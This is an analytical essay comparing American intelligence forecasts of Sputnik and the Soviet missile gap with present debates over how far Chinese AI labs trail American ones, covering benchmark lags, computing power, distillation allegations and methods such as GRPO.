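Eisenhower had good strategic warning of Sputnik but almost no tactical warning. Strategic warning means telling a government that an event is likely, or that a rival is capable of it, during some period, while tactical warning means telling it the date.

The distinction between a capability and a prediction can serve as an excuse, since an agency that says a rival could do many things will sometimes be right. Before Sputnik, the CIA had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite. In 1958, CIA reviewers looking back at the estimates on the Soviet Union wrote that the agency had been very proud of itself after the launch, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

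The reviewers were slightly too hard on their colleagues. In the CIA's March 1957 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, the agencies also judged that the Soviets would probably try hard to launch the first satellite. The American satellite was not due before 1958. A reader who put those facts together would have expected a Soviet launch in late 1957 or soon after, although the agencies did not state that conclusion.

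A later review found that the same estimate had been based more on "educated guesses" than on hard facts. ORE had used almost the same words about its atomic forecast in 1946. Scoville told CIA trainees in 1961 that Sputnik was a case in which "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He thought harder facts would have made policymakers take more notice.

Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She recalled winning a case of champagne in a bet with Jack White, an OSI colonel who had refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said.

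Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave a launch date. According to The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was still ordering his engineers to hurry that summer, and in May their rocket had yet to fly successfully, so nobody in Moscow could have been sure of October either. But the CIA did have the July report of "September or October". If White held back information like that, the agency caused its own failure of tactical warning, and Ryan and Keeley's verdict of no failure is too generous.

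White's reason was that he distrusted Soviet honesty. A low opinion of Soviet engineers is a different reason, but it can have the same effect on a forecast. His colleagues soon took the opposite view of Soviet honesty, and in December 1957 the agencies noted that Soviet announcements about missile tests had generally been based on real performance or assured capability.

### Who was surprised

Anyone who read the newspapers could have known that a Soviet satellite was coming. In April 1955 the Soviets announced a commission on space travel, whose first tasks included building an automatic laboratory in space. In September 1956 they said they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme involving nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In the summer of 1957 a scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the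 next few months". On the morning of 4 October, the day of the launch, the *New York Times* carried a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's rockets.

Many Americans had not noticed these statements or had not believed them. General Medaris said it was fashionable to regard Soviet scientists as "retarded folk", which would explain the disbelief. But his army missile agency had lost the contest to build the American satellite launcher, which gave him a reason to blame Washington's contempt for the Soviets. He was probably right about some of the public, but a simpler reason is that most people do not follow announcements by scientific committees. James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser after the launch, also thought Americans were alarmed partly because secrecy had kept them from knowing what their own country was building.

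Most of Congress did not know about the satellite forecast either. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the CIA had kept senior members fully informed, but Minshall was almost certainly not among them. In January 1958 the agency searched its records of eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two congressional committees and found no mention of the forecast. Minshall was wrong about what the CIA knew, but he had no way of finding out.

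Officials who had read the estimates were surprised by the Soviets' rocketry rather than by the satellite itself. On 10 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council that the government had always thought the Soviets could orbit a satellite, but that their skill in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced than the competence with which we had credited them". His remark is the best evidence in the Sputnik record that the United States underestimated the Soviets.

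The estimates partly support him. In March 1957 the agencies had "no direct evidence" that the Soviets were developing an intercontinental missile, but assumed it was a high priority. After the Soviets announced a successful test in August, Dulles would not confirm it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him telling the council on 12 September that some of the expected signs of such a test were missing. By 23 September he accepted that the Soviets had probably tested one.

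The Soviets had not expected the uproar. Boris Chertok, one of the engineers, said fifty years later that neither the engineers nor the Soviet press had at first grasped the launch's historical significance. Khrushchev had rushed to launch because he feared that the Americans would be first, and the engineers had put aside a satellite of about 1,000 kilograms for a much simpler one. The Americans also thought the Soviets might be about to win, but Eisenhower cared less than Khrushchev about being first.

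### Whose Germans

A few hours after the launch, an American military official complained, "We've got the wrong Germans!" American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* says he was mistaken, because most of the German rocket scientists the Soviets had captured had already gone home. Americans had generally believed they had the right Germans. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's wartime V-2 ballistic missile, was working for Medaris.

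The CIA's analysts knew a good deal about the Germans' work for the Soviets, largely from Germans who had returned home. The agencies described this work in detail in the March 1957 estimate. The Soviets had seized complete V-2s and factory equipment, and were test-firing V-2s by the autumn of 1947. German engineers raised the thrust of the V-2's engine from 25 to 35 tons, and Soviet factories had reportedly built between 100 and 250 of the improved engines by 1950. German teams also designed larger missiles on paper, including one with 100 tons of thrust that was meant to carry a 6,600-pound warhead 1,600 nautical miles.

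The agencies knew of no German design that the Soviets had fully developed. They judged that by about 1948 the Soviets could largely do without German help, except in guidance. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special estimate completed in December 1957, added that the Soviets had kept the Germans relatively isolated from their own missile programme. The Soviets had treated the Germans on the atomic project in much the same way.

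Germans who saw little of the Soviet programme could not say much about how far it relied on their drawings. The strongest sign that the Soviets worked independently is how far they got afterwards. The R-7, which launched Sputnik, had a central core with four boosters strapped round it and produced roughly 400 tons of thrust at lift-off, about sixteen times as much as a V-2. The Germans gave the Soviets a head start of some years, but a team whose best production engine gave 35 tons of thrust did not build the R-7 for them.

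American analysts did underrate the R-7, even after it had flown. In December most of the agencies thought that its first stage probably had a pair of 100-ton engines or one large engine of about the same power. The army's intelligence chief thought a single engine of about 120 tons more likely. The analysts had calculated the least thrust that could have lifted the two satellites launched by then, and they had seen evidence of a 100-ton engine but nothing bigger. The method was reasonable, but it gave only a minimum, which they treated as the likely answer. The engineers of 1947 had done much the same when they took the American timetable as the fastest possible.

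The estimate of March 1957 shows little contempt for Soviet technology. The agencies wrote that the Soviet Union had "a number of the world's outstanding aerodynamicists" and had led the world in solid rocket propellants during the war. They called a 100-ton engine "an outstanding achievement in advanced technology" and described the guidance system of the anti-aircraft missiles around Moscow as unique and of native Soviet design. They wrote this seven months before Sputnik, when, according to Medaris, it was fashionable to hold the opposite view of Soviet abilities.

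The United States had the better German rocket engineers but still lost the race to launch a satellite. Von Braun's group had offered to launch one with an existing rocket, and the Eisenhower administration had rejected the offer.

### Why Eisenhower chose the slower rocket

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, and the Soviets soon said that they would too. That autumn the administration chose the Naval Research Laboratory's proposal for a new rocket called Vanguard over the army's proposal to use its Redstone missile. Two of Vanguard's stages were still in development, and it would be ready in 1958 at the earliest, a year later than the army's rocket.

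Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite separate from the military missile programmes. The missiles had higher priority, and he did not want a scientific project to delay them or expose their technology. Vanguard was unclassified and would carry better instruments. The separation was partly for show, since military laboratories developed all American rockets, including Vanguard.

His administration also wanted to establish "freedom of space", the legal principle that a satellite may pass over any country, because it hoped to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit later. An aircraft needs permission to fly over another country, and in 1955 nobody knew whether a satellite would. If a peaceful scientific satellite flew over other countries first and no government objected, spy satellites would be easier to defend. A satellite launched on an army missile would have set a worse precedent.

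The documents are evidence against the explanation that officials picked the slower rocket because they thought the Soviets incapable of launching a satellite. In 1954 Bissell told his superiors at the CIA that the two countries' ability to launch one was "approximately the same". The policy paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955 said the first country to succeed would gain considerable prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Dulles had written to the defense secretary in January 1955 about the "incalculable international prestige" at stake, in a letter quoted by VOA's *Declassified Documents Say US Knew Sputnik Was Soon to Orbit* (2017).

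A year later the warnings were stronger. By April 1956 OSI thought the Soviets might launch a satellite in 1957 or even earlier, and Scoville warned Dulles of serious damage to American scientific prestige if they launched first. In May the council discussed whether to continue Vanguard, whose cost was rising. Eisenhower kept the programme but did nothing to speed it up. He put off a proposal for six more satellites and remarked that he had never been "notably enthusiastic" about the programme.

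Karl Weber, who wrote the CIA's history of OSI, was still exasperated in 1972: "Time was a secondary factor!" Weber, Ryan and Keeley all blame the president rather than the agency, as one might expect from the agency's own historians. But Eisenhower's officials described the choice in the same way. Quarles told the council after the launch that the government had never made being first a major objective. He was defending a decision that had just gone badly, so the papers of 1955 and 1956 are stronger evidence, and they support his account.

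Eisenhower had accepted that the Soviets might be first and thought it would not matter much, but he misjudged how people would react. At his press conference, he said that the satellite and the missile were "related only indirectly" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). That was true of the American programmes, which he had kept separate, but the next day Dulles told the council that the Soviets had combined theirs. Most Americans were frightened by the rocket that launched Sputnik rather than by the satellite itself.

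The Soviets helped Eisenhower on the legal question. Quarles pointed out that Sputnik had flown over practically every country on earth and that none had protested. But in early December the government postponed its first attempt to launch a satellite, in full view of reporters, and the secretary of state said the publicity had had "a terrible effect" on foreign relations, according to minutes published by NASA. The army then got its chance and put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Vanguard followed on 17 March; in October its launch had been planned for that month, according to the Eisenhower Foundation.

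### The missile gap

After Sputnik the estimates of Soviet missiles rose steeply. In March 1957 the agencies had expected the first few Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In December they moved that date about two years earlier and added estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead.

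| Date of forecast | Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1957 | NIE | The first few | 1960–61 |
| December 1957 | Special NIE | 10 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 |
| December 1957 | Special NIE | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | NIE | 500 | 1962 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150, then 400 | Mid-1961, mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | Air force | 200, then 700 | Mid-1961, mid-1963 |
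| August 1960 | Army and navy | 50, then 200 | Mid-1961, mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | NIE | 50 to 100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | NIE | 10 to 25 | Already in place |

The August 1958 figure comes from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, who worked on the White House staff, compared the estimates. The 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961). A 1961 document published by the State Department gives the range of 50 to 100 and says that the CIA already thought it "probably too high".

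In September 1961 the agencies cut the figure again, explaining in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that new information gave them a much firmer basis. They put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and said the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from "a few" of them. Only the air force disagreed, estimating about 50. The forecast of 500 missiles had been 20 to 50 times too high, or perhaps 10 to 25 times if each launcher had a second missile in reserve. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona reconnaissance satellites with settling the question. The missile gap had been in the United States' favor. Sputnik had helped to establish the freedom of space that allowed Corona to fly over the Soviet Union.

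The agencies' forecasts were more accurate before Sputnik than after it. In August 1960 most of the agencies believed that the Soviets had had about ten usable missiles since 1 January that year. The army's intelligence chief thought they had only an emergency capability, probably from test sites, and the navy's thought the evidence did not support even ten missiles. The date forecast in March 1957 was therefore about right or a little late, while the date forecast that December was at least six months too early.

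Bird and Bird blame the missile gap on Soviet secrecy, poor collection, biased analysis, boasts from Moscow and the real success of the Soviet tests. Secrecy had also surrounded the Soviet bomb, but American analysts had expected the bomb later than it came. In 1949 a lack of evidence had made them doubt that the Soviets had a graphite reactor. In 1960 analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range, yet they still expected hundreds of launchers within three years. The army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

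The agencies had so little to count that they reasoned from what the Soviets ought to want. They calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases would need, admitted that the answers varied too much to be useful, and fell back on three invented production programmes. Each service then chose the programme it thought most likely. The air force, whose own bomber and missile forces stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, chose the highest, and the army and navy chose the lowest. These choices fit the services' interests, though interest may not have been the whole reason for them.

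Soviet engineers could probably have built many more missiles than they did. The agencies later said that the first model, the R-7, was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Its size suited it to launching satellites but made it a poor weapon. Americans saw the satellites and assumed that the weapons would follow. They made the same kind of error in the 1950s when they expected Sweden and Canada to seek the bomb because those countries could have built one.

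### Underrated in 1949, overrated by 1960

American estimates erred in both directions, putting the Soviet bomb too late and counting 500 missiles that did not exist, so a constant habit of underrating the Soviets cannot explain them. Some overestimates also predated Sputnik, so the launch did not simply turn contempt into fear. The satellite forecasts of 1956 had been too early, and in September 1957, three weeks before the launch, Dulles told the council that the Soviets had fewer heavy bombers on their airfields than the agencies had expected.

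American intelligence did not always overestimate Soviet capabilities either. In 1961 the reconnaissance that led analysts to lower their estimate of intercontinental missiles supported their existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. According to The Space Review, the CIA at first expected the Soviet moon-landing programme of the 1960s to progress faster than it did, but it also wrongly judged the Proton rocket too weak to send a crew round the moon.

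If contempt caused the error of 1949, the first Soviet bomb may have ended the analysts' contempt. That would explain the respectful tone of the March 1957 estimate, and nothing in the Sputnik record rules it out. But respect did not make forecasters accurate. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* records that George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised Eisenhower, thought the 1958 estimate "somewhat harsh toward real Soviet capabilities". He expected the Soviets to have close to 100 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1959, but they had about ten at most.

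## Whether rival AI labs are only followers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1, the American model it most resembled, and within days the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". People kept using the phrase, and they kept arguing about whether Chinese labs are only followers, meaning that they advance mainly by repeating what American labs have done.

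DeepSeek's R1 is more like Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic bomb test, than like Sputnik. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, whereas nobody had orbited a satellite before Sputnik. The Soviet bomb also repeated something the Americans had done, and it too came sooner than most of them expected. R1 did resemble Sputnik in one respect, because specialists had seen it coming. Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, wrote that week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people should have taken notice a month earlier, when DeepSeek released its V3 model, and that Anthropic certainly had.

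### Two views of the Chinese labs

One half of the follower view concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*.

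The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

People who reject the follower view can point to the 1940s. Americans who thought little of Soviet engineers said before 1949 that the Soviets could not build an atomic bomb, and afterwards that they had stolen it. Someone who now says that Chinese labs would be far behind without American chips and answers may be underestimating Chinese engineers in the same way. On this view, those engineers can work around a shortage themselves. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made that case within days of R1's release, suggesting that the controls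 might even be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use their limited computing power more efficiently.

Chips and distillation are separate questions, though both camps tend to treat them as one. A lab may have few chips and still be highly original, or have plenty and still copy.

### Amodei's defence of a lead

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead and argued for stricter controls on chip exports. Despite these two reasons to belittle DeepSeek, he called its staff "very talented engineers" and credited them with "genuine and impressive innovations".

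Amodei based his argument on costs. Labs get better models by spending more on training, and every year they also find ways to get the same result with less computing. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching the American models of a year before should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, which he generously estimated would halve the cost again. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much to train as they did. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on V3's training run, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on the model Amodei compared it with.

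He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older" for much less money. R1 impressed him less because its method, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers, was so new that a small budget still produced large gains. Several companies could therefore achieve such gains for the time being.

The estimate of seven to ten months has held up. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that compares models by their scores on a general index, places V3 at 9.8 months behind the first American model to reach its level. Amodei explained the lag by chips, money and dates, which others could check. Even if he had been wrong about any of these, he would not have committed the condescension error, because he did not base his estimate on a low opinion of the people who built V3.

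### How far behind they are

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Most leading American labs keep theirs private and sell access to the models. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so people often use how far open-weight models trail the best private ones as a measure of how far China trails the United States.

Raschka (2026) published the latest figures on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He measures each model's lag by counting the days between the first public release of a closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps comparable over time. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1, which was released on 12 September 2024.

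The current leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Raschka's figure for the lag had risen to 93 days by 3 December, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Customers had been able to use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, and the lag counted to that date was 52 days.

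Other groups find longer lags, mostly because they use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a research group's repeated measurements of the gap. The group's general index combines many tests into one score. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version that covers only cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Governments also run their own tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and the British government's AI Security Institute covers cybersecurity in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

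| Source | When | Ability tested | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of open-weight models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | General | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
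| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and two Claude models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | November 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Every figure in the table is positive, so on this evidence the lag is real, but its length is much less certain. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model six months older, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with one only 3.4 months older. Sources also disagree about whether the Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other things. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general capability, while CAISI estimates a shorter one.

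Some of the shorter estimates probably understate how far behind the Chinese labs are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a lab's training data, deliberately or by accident, and raise its models' scores. This can happen at American labs too, but the result suggests that open-weight labs benefit more.

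The lag of open-weight models is also different from China's lag. According to SemiAnalysis, the first open model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models of every nationality as in "perpetual catch-up". The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's measure trailed the frontier by 177 days, about three months more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese nationality were the handicap, one would expect Kimi to trail by more than Ergo.

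The open-weight models have also been catching up. In December 2024 V3 matched an American model from March 2024, and in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched one from about March 2026, so the open-weight models covered roughly two years of American progress in eighteen months. Starting from V3 makes the gain look larger, because its gap is the widest on the website's record. Labs could also narrow the gap by copying, but the narrowing does rule out the idea that followers must trail by a fixed distance.

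### Whether computing power explains the lag

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of one of the largest AI sites in China, much as wartime photo-interpreters sized up factories. Satellite images of Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, showed four finished buildings with dense rows of cooling towers. Cottier and Bye used the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw, which they put at 286 megawatts. One building did not seem to be running yet. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the other three were likely to hold, and arrived at about 105,000 of one model and 8,000 of an older one.

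Huawei's newer chip does about three quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, a standard unit for such comparisons. Horinger therefore had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. No other Chinese site examined was likely to be much bigger than Horinger. The national imbalance is similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

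These figures are much better than the uranium estimates of 1947, but people can misuse them in the same way, by treating a rival's supply of one input as the limit on its progress. Amodei's guess about falling costs gives a rough check. If a given level of ability gets four times cheaper every year, a lab with a fraction of its rival's computing power has to wait for costs to fall by the same factor:

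*expected lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(4)*

A lab with half its rival's computing power would be six months behind. With a ratio of 1 to 7, that of the two countries' shares, the lag would be 17 months. With a ratio of 1 to 14, that of the two sites, it would be 23 months. The measured lags are about two to seven months, or up to ten on private tests. A seven-month lag corresponds to a lab with slightly less than half its rival's computing power.

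The formula is crude. Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, and a country's stock of chips is a poor measure of the size of any one training run, since American labs use many chips to serve their customers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which photographs of Inner Mongolia do not show. Still, the gap in computing power is so much larger than the gap in performance that the Chinese labs must have made up much of the difference in some way other than chips.

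Chips do hold them back in other ways. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it could not meet demand. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines.

The shortage may not last either. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the American and British hold on uranium could not last because low-grade ore was plentiful. Advanced chips are different because they can't be mined. Amodei adds that a country might hide $1 billion worth of smuggled chips, but probably not $100 billion worth.

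### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model questions, keep the useful answers and train a weaker "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers later used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

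The American agencies make a far bigger allegation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They name DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as products of this work and say the practice makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

China's embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. Chinese officials took a softer line in private. According to an American official, when the US side raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, without promising anything specific. An official familiar with the talks also told Reuters that Washington sees distillation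 as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

Neither side gave a figure, but the agencies' numbers help a little. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that, so the great majority of V3's training data must have come from elsewhere. But a small amount of data can matter a lot in later training, when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. The Shanghai researchers thought it worth collecting 10,750 examples for a model with 72 billion parameters.

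Distillation can pass on a teacher model's knowledge, style and way of solving problems, provided that its reasoning is visible. OpenAI let users see only o1's final answers, while R1 was, according to Amodei, the first model to show its reasoning to users. DeepSeek therefore could not have built R1 just by saving what o1 displayed. But the agencies list the extraction of hidden reasoning among the companies' tactics, so DeepSeek may have obtained some of o1's reasoning that way.

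A student model cannot get its teacher's design, training methods, or the chips to run it on from the teacher's answers. Reuters reports that distillation can neither reproduce a leading model's full abilities nor remove the need for advanced computing power. The agencies say that the Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model. A student may beat one teacher by learning from several, but it would still have difficulty surpassing all of them. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

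The dates also limit how much distillation can explain. Outsiders can't distill a model until its lab releases it. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 within 52 days of its release, which is little time to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have distilled earlier American models, but then it had to make the remaining improvements itself.

Copying is a reason to expect a rival sooner, as it was with the drawings that Fuchs supplied. The agencies' claim that distillation shortens development is consistent with this and gives no reason to expect a long lead.

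### Methods that began in Chinese labs

DeepSeek has published at least one method that Western labs adopted, so it is not only a follower. It described the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in early 2024 and later used it to train R1.

The older way of rewarding a model for good answers uses a second model to predict how well the first will do on each question, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO doesn't need the second model. Developers instead have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the scores' spread). Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, gets it right twice, and earns one point for each right answer. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of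 about 1.7 and each wrong one about –0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones.

The French company Mistral trained its reasoning model Magistral with a version of GRPO in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used the method for one of its open models.

Amodei named two further advances in V3. DeepSeek found a much more efficient way to manage the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results about all the earlier text as it writes. It also improved mixture of experts, a design from outside China in which only a small part of the model works on any given word. Amodei expected American labs to apply DeepSeek's efficiency methods soon, unless they had already found them. Those labs publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was right.

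This is enough to show that DeepSeek, at least, is not only a follower. But all three are ways of getting more from less computing power. The larger change of 2024 was training models to reason at length, and OpenAI was the first to release such a model to the public. Judging by the published record, the Chinese labs look like the Soviet bomb designers of about 1951, who began by copying an American design and soon improved on it.

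### Dated forecasts and what happened

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the United States was two to three years ahead of China in AI. By that December, DeepSeek's V3 model was less than ten months behind, and Schmidt had to change his mind. His error is the closest parallel in AI to the American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb in the 1940s, but a wrong estimate is not evidence of what he thought of Chinese engineers.

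American officials have been more cautious. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American labs got better at detecting distillation. Analysts cited in Shen's July article, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), said that Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

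| Who and when | Forecast or judgment | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2024 | A lead of two to three years | Far too long |
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 matches American models 7 to 10 months older | Right: 9.8 months on one index |
| Amodei, January 2025 | American computing clusters would pull much further ahead | Right |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Several companies could make good reasoning models, but only briefly | Wrong so far |
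| Brookings, January 2025 | Chip controls may be speeding up Chinese AI | Unclear: the models caught up, the chips did not |
| Kratsios, April 2026 | Distilled abilities may not last | No sign of it yet |
| Analysts, July 2026 | Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks" | About 14 weeks behind at release |

Amodei was right about hardware but wrong about what would follow from it. He thought the easy gains from training models to reason would soon run out, and that companies without huge budgets would then fall behind. Twenty-one months later, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at its launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only one other model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No open-weight model had ranked as high before. Amodei might say that the effect of hardware is merely late, but that would be convincing only if the Chinese labs fell behind quite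 soon.

The "weeks" forecast has the same problem of specification that Gordin found in predictions about the Soviet bomb. It could mean that the gap would shrink to a few weeks or that it would begin to shrink in a few weeks. If it meant the former, the analysts were too optimistic about China, because Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The next version was nine weeks behind, which a generous reader could count as "weeks".

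### Google after 2023

Google was the most widely discussed follower in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people concluded that Google had lost its lead, though Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT was built.

By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the two leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February, which implies that Google had been near the front, fallen behind and returned within a year.

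Google was behind in 2023, but a lag of some months did not prove that it could not lead. It trailed even though it had none of the disadvantages people attribute to Chinese labs, which makes it a useful control. It had its own chips, plenty of money and no export controls to contend with. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 in the Artificial Analysis ranking, two points below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which placed second. It would seem odd to conclude from this that Google's engineers can only copy.

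### What the released models leave out

The CIA's analysts in 1949 could not examine a Soviet bomb before the first test, whereas anyone can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, which makes contempt for rival labs harder to sustain. Evidence against Schmidt's estimate appeared within months, while the CIA's estimate of mid-1953 stood for more than a year before any evidence contradicted it. Gordin, who compares the two cases, thinks today's forecasters have the harder job in other respects. The Americans of the 1940s had to watch one adversary and one technology, which they already understood. AI forecasters have to follow many competitors, whose secrets are corporate rather than military, and there is no settled definition of what those competitors are racing towards.

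Unreleased models are as hidden as Kurchatov's reactor was. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and this can bias his figures in either direction:

*measured lag = true lag + follower's delay before release – leader's delay before release*

Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 to itself for 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. The true lag would then be 124 days, not the measured 64. If Moonshot had waited longer than Anthropic, the true lag would be shorter than the measured one. Outsiders seldom know either delay, and an analyst who instead assumes that a Chinese lab treats its best models as an American lab would is mirror imaging.

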